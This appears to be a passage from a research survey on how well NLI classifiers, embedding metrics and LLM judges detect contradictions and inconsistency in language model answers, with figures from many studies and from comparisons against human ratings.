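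Giving a judge more text doesn't always help, though. *CLASH* (2026) looks for contradictions in three collections of policy documents. An LLM asked to list every self-contradiction in an entire document found over 90% of them, but fewer than 14% of those it listed were real. A two-stage system with an LLM as verifier scored 41 to 61 F1 points higher on the same contradictions. Together with the *VISTA* result, this suggests giving a judge two specific statements and their context instead of asking it to search a long transcript for contradictions.

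*CLASH* also tested DeBERTa, the type of classifier behind many consistency metrics. Its F1 scores on the three collections were 0.61, 0.47 and 0.33, compared with 0.84, 0.87 and 0.92 for the two-stage system. On the last collection, a larger DeBERTa with more varied NLI training gained only half a point. The classifier did worst when the conflict depended on context, and it almost always missed contradictions about dates or who has authority.

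### Unrelated texts that count as contradictions

NLI definitions assume that both sentences describe the same event, so a classifier can report contradictions that mean little when they don't. *RECOM* (2026) compares answers from five language models with people's replies to the same open-ended questions on Reddit. An NLI classifier labeled 22% to 36% of the pairs contradictory, depending on the model. As a control, the researchers paired answers with randomly mismatched replies, and the classifier labeled 23.9% of those pairs contradictory. Two of the five models had contradiction rates at or slightly below that level.

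A high contradiction rate would be plausible for the real pairs, because people on Reddit disagree, but not for random pairs, nearly all of which should be neutral. An evaluator who compares all of a model's statements from different conversations could get a similar rate even if the model never contradicts itself. Reddit replies are full of jokes and slang, so the rate may be lower for a model's own statements, which a random-pair control would test.

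### Comparing several answers to the same question

The task is easier for semantic entropy and similar metrics, since all the answers respond to one question. Hoche and colleagues built a diagnostic for this case from real model answers to factual questions. Each test uses 1,000 pairs, except the one on shared endings, for which they found only 491. The last column gives the scores of an encoder they trained as a fix.

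| Pair of answers | Same answer? | Off-the-shelf score | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct answer and a copy with the key fact changed | No | 0.91 (sentence encoder) | 0.45 |
| A correct and an incorrect answer that end in the same four words | No | 0.87 (a language model's internal vectors) | 0.35 |
| The shortest and the longest correct answer | Yes | 0.29 (NLI classifier) | 0.80 |
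| A correct sentence and the bare reference answer | Yes | 0.27 (NLI classifier), 0.36 (sentence encoder) | 0.57 |

For the pairs in the top row, the researchers had the language model that wrote the answers change only the key fact. In one pair, the first answer names Charles Darwin as the author of *The Origin of Species*, the second names Alfred Wallace, and both say the book came out in 1859. The sentence encoder gave such pairs an average cosine of 0.91, but it gave only 0.36 to a correct sentence and its short form, such as "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris". Cao found the same weakness with negations and paraphrases.

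The internal vectors in the next row come from the end of each answer and mostly reflect the last words, so a shared ending has a large effect. For example, "Heath Ledger played the role in the film" and "Jack Nicholson played the role in the film" differ only at the start, so their vectors are likely to be similar.

The NLI scores are entailment probabilities averaged over both directions, which somewhat exaggerates the classifier's faults. "Charles Darwin" doesn't entail "Charles Darwin, who published it in 1859", so a perfect classifier would give a high probability in one direction and a low one in the other, for an average near 0.5. The actual score of 0.29 is well below that. A low entailment score also doesn't mean that the classifier labeled the pair a contradiction, because it may have labeled it "neutral". These failures therefore distort semantic entropy, which requires entailment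 in both directions, more than they distort a contradiction rate.

The diagnostic gives no NLI score for the contradictory pairs, so it can't show which method is best overall. But it shows that each method has a serious weakness on ordinary model output, and that these weaknesses bias scores in opposite directions.

### Split and merged groups

Mistakes in semantic entropy's comparison step either split answers that mean the same thing or merge answers that don't. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how splitting makes a model look less certain and merging makes it look more certain.

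The effect is large with few answers. For the five replies about memory, four say no and one says yes, which gives an entropy of 0.50 nats. If one of the four is much wordier than the rest and the classifier splits it off, the groups become 3, 1 and 1:

−(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) = 0.31 + 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.95

One false split has nearly doubled the score, and classifier errors distort comparisons between models even more. If a model says no all five times but the classifier splits off one reply for its length, the groups of 4 and 1 give an entropy of 0.50, which is the score that the model that really contradicted itself should get. If the classifier also merges the contradictory model's "yes" with its four "no" replies, that model gets a perfect score of 0.

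How often such mistakes happen depends on the kind of answer. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that grouping with a very large DeBERTa classifier was 94% accurate for short factual answers. Claude 4.5 checked the groups, and the researchers reviewed its verdicts by hand. This is good evidence that NLI grouping can work well on the kinds of questions it was developed for.

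The remaining 6%, though a small share, are worrying for honesty evaluations because most of these errors were false splits between replies that all expressed a lack of knowledge, often in long refusals or phrases such as "I am not sure, but...". A model that admits ignorance in varied wording would therefore look less consistent than one that repeats the same guess.

Chejarla (2026), in *Anchor and Check*, looked for the opposite error, in which different answers are merged. A small DeBERTa classifier had merged 9,812 pairs of short answers, and one person checked a random 200 of them. Sixteen merges (8%) were clearly wrong and another nine were debatable. Most of the clear errors joined two unrelated names, such as the television character Bagpuss and the cartoon ghost Casper. Others joined more similar things, such as kiwano and kiwi, which are different fruits. Chejarla acknowledges that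 a larger classifier would probably avoid many of these errors. The audit covered only merged pairs, so it can't show how many answers the classifier wrongly kept apart.

Exact matching, a simpler method, worked better than the NLI classifier on these questions. Chejarla's default comparison ignores capitalization, punctuation and articles, then requires an exact match. Replacing it with the classifier lowered the AUROC for detecting wrong answers by 1.1 to 2.6 points on the two short-answer datasets. Exact matching does not work for answers in full sentences, but an evaluator who can restrict replies to a name, a number, or yes or no may not need a classifier.

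### Templates, extra detail and length

Formatting alone can change a classifier's scores. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) wanted to use semantic entropy to decide when a small model should pass a question to a larger one. They wrapped each answer in a "Question: ... Answer: ..." template to give the NLI classifier some context. This lowered the entailment probabilities, even for nearly identical answers, and raised the entropy. They fixed the problem by removing the template, but they give no figures.

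This result seems to conflict with the usual advice to include the question. Kuhn and colleagues put the question in front of each answer and still got more than 90% of their comparisons right. The classifier's errors probably came from the template's labels, which look nothing like MultiNLI's sentences, rather than from the question. Two implementations of the same published method can therefore give different scores because of their template labels, which few papers report.

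Added detail also made consistent answers look inconsistent. When Pishehvar and colleagues asked for the capital of Australia, several samples correctly named Canberra but then invented a history, a region or some statistics. A short answer doesn't entail these extras, so the entropy was close to its maximum even though nearly all the answers agreed on the capital. The researchers solved this by extracting a brief final answer from each response and grouping only those.

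Extraction works when the evaluator cares about a single fact. But the invented details were false, and after extraction nobody checks whether they agree with each other. Extraction could also remove the hedge from "Probably Canberra, but I'm not certain", and an honesty evaluation should keep that hedge.

Long answers are a problem for other metrics too. In *OpenHalDet*, the *SelfCheckGPT* test splits a response into sentences, averages each sentence's contradiction probability over the other samples, and reports the highest average. The original method scores each sentence separately. Taking the maximum helps find a single false claim in a long response, but a twenty-sentence response also has twenty chances of a false alarm. Each comparison also stops at 512 tokens, so the classifier doesn't process the rest of a longer sample. *OpenHalDet* does avoid one problem with the original formula,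 which omits the neutral class, by using the probabilities for all three labels.

### Planted errors and errors that models make

Researchers often test a metric on errors they planted themselves, because they then know the right verdict. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, shows how misleading this can be. The study covers systems that retrieve a document and answer from it, and asks whether a detector can find answers that the document doesn't support. The main detector combines embedding similarity, NLI entailment and a word-level similarity measure. Sinha set its threshold separately for each dataset so that it would catch about 95% of the unsupported answers, then counted how many supported answers it also flagged:

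| Dataset | Source of the unsupported answers | Supported answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 0% |
| WikiBio | Biographies by GPT-3 | 50% |
| RAGTruth | Six language models | 88% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 100% |

Almost any similarity measure can detect a swapped answer because it is about something else, but ChatGPT's errors stay on topic and match the style of the source. OpenAI's large embedding model also flagged every supported HaluEval answer, so a better encoder did not help. GPT-4o-mini, used as an LLM judge, flagged only 7% of them.

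The gap between 100% and 7% overstates the judge's advantage over embeddings. The judge caught only 67% of the unsupported answers, while the other methods caught about 95%, and a detector that flags fewer answers will raise fewer false alarms. Sinha estimates that if the embedding threshold were loosened to catch 67% of unsupported answers, it would still flag around 78% of supported ones, which is worse than flagging 67% of all answers at random. The judge therefore still has an advantage when both methods catch the same share of unsupported answers.

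The case against NLI is weaker. An ensemble of two NLI classifiers caught 93% of the errors but also flagged 57% of the supported answers. That false-alarm rate is poor, but nobody knows what the judge's rate would be if it also caught 93% of the errors. The judge was more accurate overall, at 80% against 67%.

The 50% figure for WikiBio is also uncertain. About 92% of the 238 texts contain hallucinations, so only about 19 are supported, and a few texts could change the figure considerably.

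All of these tests compare an answer with a source document, rather than comparing two statements by the same model, which are usually similar in length. The result on swapped answers still applies to consistency metrics. If an evaluator validates a metric on contradictions made by swapping answers between questions, a perfect score is almost no evidence of how well the metric detects contradictions on the same topic.

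### Metrics that do well on one benchmark and fail on the next

In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared several hallucination metrics with human labels on five sets of responses to see whether success on one benchmark carries over to others. One metric, Critic, is an NLI classifier trained on dialogue. It scored 0.74 to 0.83 on the three sets of conversations from the Begin benchmark, but 0.49 and 0.53 on the two sets from HaluEval, where random guessing scores 0.50 to 0.56.

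One of the two HaluEval sets also consists of dialogue, and Critic scored 0.49 on it, so a shift from conversation to question answering can't be the whole explanation. The Begin responses come from older models such as GPT-2 and T5, while the HaluEval errors come from ChatGPT. A metric may work on one generation of models and fail on the next, even when the task stays the same.

An LLM judge had the best average, 0.74, with scores ranging from 0.66 to 0.84 and never at chance level. A combination of several metrics averaged 0.72 but scored only 0.42 on HaluEval's dialogues. The averages mix two kinds of score, so small differences between them mean little.

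Kulkarni and colleagues also found that a pretrained consistency evaluator labelled every response in two of the Begin sets a hallucination. Most of those responses were hallucinations, so the evaluator's correct verdicts overlapped heavily with those of better metrics, which made it look more reliable than it was. Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately would expose this problem, because the specificity would be zero.

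Google's Gemma models often declined to answer, and a metric based on similarity to the source text gave them low scores for this. Critic and the LLM judge scored them higher. A similarity metric can thus penalize a model for honestly declining to answer when it lacks the information.

### Training a comparison model for the purpose

Hoche and colleagues' repair is to train an encoder on the kind of text it will have to compare. They sampled ten answers to each of 3,160 factual questions from one language model, and another model marked each answer as right or wrong. Two right answers to a question count as equivalent, and a right and a wrong one count as different. Nobody has to label pairs by hand. The encoder reads the question together with each answer, and training minimizes

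loss = max(0, s⁻ − s⁺ + 0.2)

Here s⁺ is the cosine between two right answers, and s⁻ is the cosine between a right answer and a wrong one. When s⁺ is 0.80 and s⁻ is 0.91, the loss is 0.31. Once s⁻ has fallen to 0.45, the loss is zero and this example no longer affects training.

The wrong answers have to come from the same question. When they came from other questions, the encoder could succeed by recognizing the topic, and the mean AUROC for predicting errors fell from 0.759 to 0.705. Leaving out the question itself lowered the mean AUROC only to 0.742.

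Replacing the comparison step but not the aggregation improved 120 of 126 results across six models and six datasets. The best mean AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.76, and semantic entropy's rose from 0.61 to 0.73. The change was much larger in some cases, such as Phi-3.5-mini's answers to trivia questions, where semantic entropy went from 0.46, worse than chance, to 0.84. The models could answer at any length, and NLI comparisons work poorly on such answers. *BEACON* (2026) found a similarly low AUROC of 0.595 for semantic entropy with a DeBERTa classifier.

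These numbers measure how well disagreement predicts wrong answers, which can differ from how well the encoder detects contradictions. The standard cutoff for grouping two answers was a similarity of 0.5. Raising it to 0.7 improved the AUROC further, even though the average similarity between a correct sentence and its own short form is only 0.57, so the stricter cutoff would separate many such pairs. Even the 0.5 cutoff is only slightly above the 0.45 average for answers with the key fact changed.

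The method also assumes that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing. This assumption works for "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?", and it should stop the encoder from treating "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different when both are right. But two answers that both name Darwin and give different publication dates could also count as equivalent, because the label depends only on the fact the question asks for. Questions about a model's own values or intentions usually have no answer key, so an evaluator couldn't produce the same training labels for them. Using this encoder on those questions would again mean applying it to a new domain.

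## Comparisons with human judgments of consistency

Having people compare the same answers that a metric scores tests the metric more directly than edited sentences and reference answers, which rely on labels that researchers built into the data. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Estimating LLM Consistency*. They argue that a model is consistent to the degree that people see its answers as similar in meaning, so automatic scores should match human ratings.

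### How 2,976 people rated pairs of answers

The study used 100 prompts. Half came from CoQA, a reading-comprehension dataset with questions about short stories, and half from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Wu and colleagues gave each prompt to one of three small models and sampled ten responses. This made 4,500 pairs of responses, or 2,938 without repeats.

The researchers recruited 2,976 people in the United States through Prolific, a platform for research participants. Each person rated five pairs, each from a different prompt, for similarity in meaning on a six-point scale. At least five people rated each pair, and the researchers dropped the highest and lowest ratings before averaging the rest.

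Wu and colleagues compared these averages with four automatic measures. USE is a sentence-embedding model, and BERTScore matches the two texts token by token using embeddings. BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases the texts share. The table gives Spearman correlations, which measure how similarly two methods rank the same pairs, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Model and prompts | BERTScore | BLEU | ROUGE | USE |
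|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, stories | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Gemma, real users | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Llama, stories | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Llama, real users | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Mistral, stories | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Mistral, real users | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| All responses | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

USE had the highest overall correlation with human judgments, at 0.75, but BLEU was only 0.01 lower even though it just counts matching words. Most of the correlations were clearly lower on real users' prompts. For Llama, USE's correlation fell from 0.91 to 0.70.

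Wu and colleagues suspect that the field's focus on artificial test sets explains the drop. Repeated answers may be a simpler explanation. These metrics all give identical responses their top score, and people presumably would too. The correlations seem to cover all 4,500 pairs, including the repeats. Removing repeats leaves 89% of Mistral's pairs, 56% of Llama's and 52% of Gemma's, and Mistral has by far the lowest correlations on the story questions. Responses to real users were also longer, which makes exact repeats less likely. Identical pairs may therefore account for some of the 0.91.

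The researchers also averaged the pair scores into one consistency score per response and one per prompt. At these levels, USE scores correlated with human judgments at about 0.8. The researchers also tested semantic entropy at these levels, using a RoBERTa classifier trained on MultiNLI, and it matched human judgments less well than USE did. This is the study's only result for an NLI-based method.

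The study provides no evidence about self-referential text. When Wu and colleagues selected the real prompts, they removed nine that asked about the language model itself, along with coding questions and several other kinds of prompts. The responses were also short, averaging about 53 tokens.

### Why a high correlation can hide missed contradictions

The participants rated how similar the answers were, not whether they conflicted. A rank correlation also gives every pair the same weight, so a few contradictions have little effect on it. Without ties, the formula is

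ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where *n* is the number of pairs and *d* is the difference between a pair's rank according to people and its rank according to the metric. Suppose that two of 100 pairs are contradictions and that people rank these two as the least similar. A metric puts the other 98 pairs in the same order as people do, but ranks the two contradictions as the most similar of all. Each contradiction is then 98 places out, and every other pair is two places out:

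Σd² = 2 × 98² + 98 × 2² = 19,600

The correlation is 0.88, well above the 0.75 for USE, although the metric gets both contradictions completely wrong. With five contradictions at the top instead of two, the correlation is still 0.71.

A perfect contradiction detector that gives the two contradictions one score and the other 98 pairs another would have a much lower correlation with the human ranking, only 0.24, because it scores all compatible pairs the same regardless of how similar they are. An evaluator who chose between these two metrics by correlation would reject the perfect detector and pick a useless metric.

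Wu and colleagues combined 16 statistics about the model's confidence in each token of a response and fitted the combination to the human ratings. It reached a correlation of 0.82 with those ratings, compared with 0.81 for USE. Because this method never compares two responses, the result shows that a metric can match human ratings as well as the best alternative without being able to detect whether a particular pair of responses conflicts.

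### Three conflicting sets of verdicts on privacy policies

*Privacy Washing* (Brackin, 2026) looks directly for contradictions in which one part of a company's privacy policy undermines a promise made in another. For example, a policy may promise not to sell personal data and later describe passing it to advertisers. In a pilot, an NLI classifier and a panel of three LLM judges, which decided by majority vote, compared 1,138 pairs of passages from two collections of policies. One human reviewer then read the 71 pairs that the classifier had flagged.

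The reviewer judged 45 of the 71 pairs flagged by the classifier to be genuine contradictions, 19 borderline and 7 false alarms. The panel dismissed 57 of the 71. It confirmed 126 pairs overall, but 112 of these had NLI scores below the threshold, many exactly zero. The classifier and the panel therefore agreed on only 14 of the 183 pairs that either one flagged as contradictions. The share of the classifier's flags that were correct was 63% by the reviewer's standard and only 20% by the panel's.

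Brackin thinks the panel was often too lenient. For nine companies, it dismissed every pair that the reviewer considered genuine, including all nine such pairs for Tesla. The judges sometimes read a promise too literally or found a way to reconcile it with the practice. They also distinguished between personally identifiable data and other data when the promise made no such distinction.

These look like mistakes, but the only evidence is one reviewer's opinion. The reviewer also read only the pairs that the classifier had flagged, so nobody knows how many of the other 112 are real contradictions. One of the original files is missing, and the closest surviving version gives slightly different counts, with 132 confirmed pairs, 90% of them below the threshold.

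Brackin's definition of contradiction includes cases where both statements can be true but the practice undermines the impression the promise creates. "Neutral" may be the right NLI label for some of these pairs, as it was for "I never keep conversations" and "I don't normally keep conversations". The pilot is therefore better evidence that the two methods measure different things than that the classifier misses most contradictions.

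Brackin's later system splits the policies into short statements before comparing them. Here the classifier flagged too many pairs. It gave a contradiction score above 0.95 to 562 pairs that all three judges rejected as contradictions. In one pair, the gaming company Roblox says that it does not share video data, and elsewhere that it shares usernames and email addresses with event hosts. The classifier scored this pair 0.9997, but the judges pointed out that the statements concern different types of data.

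The judges also disagreed with each other. On one of the two collections, OpenAI's model labeled 16.4% of the pairs as contradictions, while Google's labeled only 6.5%. Cohen's kappa between any two judges ranged from 0.40 to 0.59. The number of contradictions such a panel reports therefore depends heavily on which models are on it.

### Human checks of groups, summaries and explanations

Other studies have checked particular uses of NLI against human judgment, and the results range from good to very weak. One of the better results concerns the grouping step in semantic entropy. McCabe and colleagues collected 131 questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a continent on Earth", and sampled 100 responses to each from GPT-4o-mini. One annotator grouped the responses by meaning. The researchers then counted how often each automatic method agreed with the annotator about whether two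 responses belonged together.

For questions whose responses had more than one meaning, an NLI classifier, which takes little compute, agreed with the annotator on 85% of pairs. An LLM judge, the same model that had written the responses, agreed on 84%. Embedding methods scored between 66% and 82%, depending on the grouping algorithm and its settings.

An error rate of 15% still means that about seven of the 45 pairs produced by ten answers are misjudged. The test also provides little evidence about contradictions, since "Asia" and "Africa" belong in different groups but are both correct.

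NLI did much worse on long documents. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) used a small DeBERTa classifier to score summaries of clinical trials against the trial records. One annotator rated 51 of the summaries on six aspects of faithfulness. The average entailment score correlated with the overall human rating at only 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.53. The interval for the average contradiction score's correlation included zero.

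The most common fault in the summaries was making claims that the trial record did not support, and the entailment score was essentially uncorrelated with it (−0.06). Williams explains that an invented claim can be plausible and contradict nothing, so it gets an ordinary entailment score. But a classifier that worked well would label such a claim neutral and give it low entailment. A more likely problem is that almost everything scored low. Average entailment was between 0.16 and 0.25 for the three models that wrote the summaries, so the classifier probably failed to recognize many supported sentences too.

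Williams then used the same score to test a system that gives the models relevant research abstracts. Average entailment rose by 0.0125 across 1,800 summaries, with a p-value below 0.0001. With a sample this large, the rise is very unlikely to be due to chance, but that doesn't show that a human reader would find the new summaries more faithful. The 0.30 also comes from comparing summaries with their sources, so it doesn't apply directly to consistency metrics.

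*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which people and LLM judges compare two responses, choose the better one or declare a tie, and explain why. An NLI classifier then predicts the verdict from the explanation alone. When people wrote the explanations, the classifier predicted their verdicts correctly 81% to 88% of the time in six languages, but only 56% of the time in Yoruba. When LLM judges wrote them, the verdict it predicted matched the one human readers inferred in only 72% of 390 cases.

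The two measures differ slightly, because one compares the classifier with the writer's own verdict and the other with a reader's interpretation. The machine-written sample also covers only English, Norwegian and Urdu. But pairs of human readers agreed on 92% of the machine-written explanations that both had read, so the verdicts were usually easy to identify, and unclear writing can't account for the low figure. The classifier had more trouble with machine text, which is the kind of text that consistency metrics are used to compare.

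### How much people disagree with each other

Three of these checks (the privacy pilot, the answer groups and the clinical summaries) rely on a single person's judgment, which another person might not share. ChaosNLI, a 2020 dataset, shows how much people can disagree, because it has 100 people's labels for each sentence pair. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (Choi, 2026) analyzed 3,113 of its pairs, all originally from SNLI and MultiNLI.

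One pair consists of "Tourist Information offices can be very helpful" and "Some Tourist Information offices are very unhelpful". Of the 100 annotators, 25 chose entailment, 49 neutral and 26 contradiction. Each choice is defensible, because "can be" suggests that some offices are not helpful (entailment) but does not strictly imply it (neutral), and in casual conversation the two statements sound opposed (contradiction).

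Such pairs are more common in ChaosNLI than in ordinary data because the dataset was deliberately built from pairs for which only three of the original five labels agreed.

Choi tested whether logical words such as "not", "every", "most" and "only" cause the disagreement. These words change which conclusions follow from a sentence, so annotators might lose track of them. A program sorted the second sentence of each pair by which logical words it contained. Some of these words went with slightly more disagreement, but the sorting explained only 3.3% to 3.6% of the variation between pairs. Using 20 features of both sentences explained only 5%. The small difference in disagreement is also uncertain, because the program sometimes misclassified sentences and an unlucky pattern of errors could account for most of it.

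Choi's figures suggest that people do not find negated sentences much more ambiguous than others. Few of the classifier failures on negation in the minimal-pair tests are therefore likely to be reasonable differences of interpretation.

World knowledge and implied meaning seem to matter more. Annotators had also explained their labels for 498 of the pairs. Explanations that cited world knowledge or implied meaning appeared for about half of these pairs, while explanations that cited a logical conflict appeared for about a fifth.

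Annotators sometimes disagree because one of them made a mistake, such as misreading a sentence, and sometimes because careful readers interpret the same words differently. VariErr, a dataset that covers 500 of the ChaosNLI pairs, separates these cases with a second round of annotation in which people mark labels as errors. Choi's figures include 333 pairs that received more than one label in the first round. The second round rejected at least one label for 117 of them and none for the other 216 (65%). Most of the disagreement in this deliberately difficult sample therefore doesn't come from carelessness.

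### The best score a metric can reach

Noise and ambiguity both limit how well a metric can agree with people, but collecting more labels only solves the problem of noise. The table compares two invented cases in which people label a pair as either a contradiction or not. In the noisy case, there is one right answer and each person gets it wrong 10% of the time. In the ambiguous case, 60% of people sincerely see a contradiction and 40% don't. The figures show how often an ideal metric would agree with the human label if it always gave the right answer in the noisy case and the most popular answer in the ambiguous case.

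| Human label | Noisy pair | Ambiguous pair |
|---|---|---|
| One person's verdict | 90% | 60% |
| Majority of five people | 99% | 68% |
| Majority of a very large group | 100% | 100% |

With noise, a few more annotators nearly solve the problem. With ambiguity, five annotators barely help, and a very large group gives a misleading 100%, since it treats 40% of careful readers as wrong. If an evaluator compares a metric with individual annotators, the highest possible score is

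ceiling = (1/N) Σ maxₖ pᵢₖ

where pᵢₖ is the share of people who give label *k* to pair *i*, and N is the number of pairs. For example, if everyone agrees on 80% of the pairs and splits 60 to 40 on the rest, the ceiling is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 92%. A metric that scores 90% on this test is almost as good as it can be. The same 90% on a test with no ambiguity would mean that one verdict in ten is wrong.

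The ceiling can be low for contentious pairs. It was 62% for the 275 ChaosNLI pairs that Chan and colleagues started with, which was the average share of annotators who had chosen "contradiction".

The researchers chose their LLM judge by testing 13 models on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. The best, a version of Google's Gemma 4, scored 94.5%. But on 275 contentious pairs where "contradiction" was the most common human answer, it gave that answer only 71% of the time. Many people would have agreed with its other 80 verdicts. An evaluator who tests a judge only on clear cases will see a score like 94.5% and won't learn how the judge handles contentious ones.

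Correlations with human ratings also have a ceiling. If the average ratings of two separate groups of people correlate at 0.80, even an error-free metric would be expected to correlate with either group at no more than about √0.80 = 0.89. Wu and colleagues' correlation of 0.75 would then be about 0.14 below the maximum, rather than 0.25.

Researchers who evaluate honesty have another reason to treat ambiguous pairs separately. If 40 of 100 readers think two answers are compatible, the compatible reading may well be the intended one, and the pair is weak evidence that the model contradicted itself.

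### Where LLM judges do better than NLI, and where they fail

The clearest advantage of LLM judges is that they can take scope and context into account, as they did with Roblox's video data. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Stories Evolve*, used three LLM judges to find contradictions in interactive stories of up to 20 steps. The judges could report a contradiction only if all three of these conditions held:

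1. The starting situation or an earlier passage establishes a fact, explicitly or by unavoidable implication.
2. The current passage establishes a conflicting claim about the same thing at the same time.
3. The current passage doesn't state or clearly imply a change that reconciles the two.

This definition would suit many honesty evaluations, because it requires both statements to be about the same thing and allows for real changes between them. An evaluator would only have to apply the third condition to the whole transcript between the two statements.

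The judges' majority verdict matched human labels on 85.7% of 120 stories. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to stories with and without a contradiction, was 82.0%, so the judges did worse on whichever kind was rarer. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Chen and colleagues drew the 120 stories from those in which no judge had returned an "uncertain" verdict. They also didn't run an NLI classifier on the same stories, so the size of the judges' advantage is unknown. McCabe and colleagues' grouping test suggests there may be no advantage on short answers.

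LLM judges also have biases that NLI classifiers may not share, including the tendency to mark down hedged answers. Mikhailov and colleagues asked 12 judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to choose the better of two responses. When the researchers swapped the order of the responses, the judges kept their verdicts in only 65% of comparisons on average, although the most stable judges kept about 87%. The judges chose the longer response 64.9% of the time, compared with 60.2% for people. Most judges also favored responses from their own model family, typically by 5 to 11 percentage points.

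These are biases in judging quality, and they may be weaker in judging whether two statements conflict. The effect of order is easy to check because contradiction is symmetric, so a verdict that changes when the statements swap places must be wrong in one of the two orders.

Adding more judges might not help much. In the same study, the five best judges agreed with each other (kappa of 0.46) more than they agreed with people (0.28). On 8.9% of the comparisons, all five gave the same verdict, and it differed from the human label. Their majority vote did slightly worse than the best single judge. Each human label came from one annotator and was later reviewed, so some of those unanimous "errors" may be annotator mistakes or ambiguous comparisons. Still, agreement within a panel of judges is clearly weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who judged independently.

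An LLM judge's explanation is not a reliable check on its verdict either. When a judge's verdict was wrong, human readers inferred that wrong verdict from 87% of its explanations and the correct one from only 2%. Anyone who spot-checks a judge should therefore decide whether the two answers conflict before reading its explanation.

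## Studies of what models say about themselves

Honesty evaluations often include questions about the model itself, such as what it can do, what it remembers or how it would act under pressure. The answers are harder to score than answers about capital cities, because whether two statements conflict often depends on facts found in neither.

None of the studies in this report compares an NLI judge's labels with human labels on statements that AI systems make about themselves. Dialogue NLI contains many first-person sentences, but they describe the pets and hobbies of human characters, and Wu and colleagues excluded prompts about the model from their user study. The closest evidence comes from studies of chatbots that play human characters, an audit of one companion agent's memory, and research on whether models describe themselves accurately.

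### One pair of statements with four readings

Suppose, as an illustration, that an evaluator finds "I can't open links" and "I opened the page you sent" among an assistant's replies. They look contradictory, but there are at least four ways to read them:

| Reading | What happened | Do the statements conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| Different speaker | The first sentence describes the model itself. The second is a line from a librarian character in a role-play. | No |
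| Different tools | The first conversation had no browsing tool, and the second one did. | No |
| Different scope | "Open links" means visiting live websites. "The page" was a file that the user attached. | No |
| Real contradiction | Both sentences come from one conversation with no browsing tool or attachment, and both concern the same web link. | Yes |

An NLI judge receives only the two sentences, so it returns the same label in all four cases. No single label is correct for all of them, because only the bottom row is a real contradiction. An LLM judge could separate the cases if the evaluator also gave it the full transcripts and a list of the available tools. Even the real contradiction may not be a lie, because the model may wrongly believe that it opened the page.

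Checking a model's statements about itself requires deciding what "I" refers to, a problem with no close parallel in ordinary fact-checking. "I" can refer to the model (the trained network behind every conversation), an instance (one running copy in one conversation) or a persona (a character the model plays). "I have discussed this with thousands of people" may be true of the model but false of the instance.

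In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) shows how much the speaker can change between prompts in a small open model, a version of OLMo 2 with about a billion parameters. When asked whether it was conscious, the model usually said no and described itself as a program. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 samples, with details such as waking to birdsong and walking by a river. An NLI judge would probably label these self-descriptions contradictory.

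Šekrst argues that the context determines what "I" refers to in such text, so the two descriptions are about different things. Someone could reply that "I" always refers to the deployed system, which describes itself falsely in the diary. Šekrst accepts that unstable answers alone cannot settle this. An evaluator still has to choose between these views before scoring, because the diary counts as a contradiction if "I" always refers to the system, but as fiction if the context determines what "I" refers to.

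Carefully worded questions remove some of the ambiguity. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) uses about 50 base questions on sentience, each in three versions, about "you", about large language models in general and about humans. It also checks whether models' answers stay consistent when a question is negated. With yes-or-no questions, a program can check this without an NLI judge, because answering yes to both a question and its negation is a contradiction.

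### The C score

Researchers first measured this kind of consistency in chatbots that play a character. Lin, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents via Meta-Learning*, introduced the C score for chatbots whose character consists of four or five sentences. They trained a BERT classifier on Dialogue NLI, where it reached 88.43% accuracy, and used it to compare a reply *u* with each persona sentence p*ⱼ*:

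C(*u*) = Σⱼ NLI(*u*, p*ⱼ*)

Each comparison adds 1 if the reply entails the persona sentence, 0 if the two are unrelated and −1 if they conflict.

Summing the scores lets agreement cancel out contradiction. In an invented example, a character lives in Ohio, works as a nurse, has two dogs and never eats meat. The reply "I live in Ohio and work as a nurse, and my two dogs are watching me eat a steak" matches three persona sentences and contradicts one, so it scores 2. "My two dogs are asleep" contradicts nothing but scores 1. A reply that ignores the persona scores 0, as does one that matches one sentence and contradicts another.

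Human replies rarely mention much of the persona and averaged only 0.33, so a chatbot can easily outscore people by working its biography into every message. Lin and colleagues considered the score meaningful because it agreed with crowd workers' ratings. Human replies ranked first and the researchers' own method second on both measures, but the two weakest systems ranked in opposite orders. The differences between those two were small, and four systems are too few to validate a metric.

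The score was still in use in 2025, when Jun and Lee (2025), in *Exploring Persona Sentiment Sensitivity in Personalized Dialogue Generation*, used it on about 58,000 generated dialogues. They compared characters with negative traits and characters with positive ones:

| Model | C score, negative | C score, positive | Contradictions, negative | Contradictions, positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.444 | 0.428 | 14.71% | 9.83% |
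| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.520 | 0.452 | 13.48% | 8.84% |
| Ministral-8B | 0.778 | 0.595 | 9.93% | 5.78% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.423 | 0.465 | 13.57% | 7.58% |

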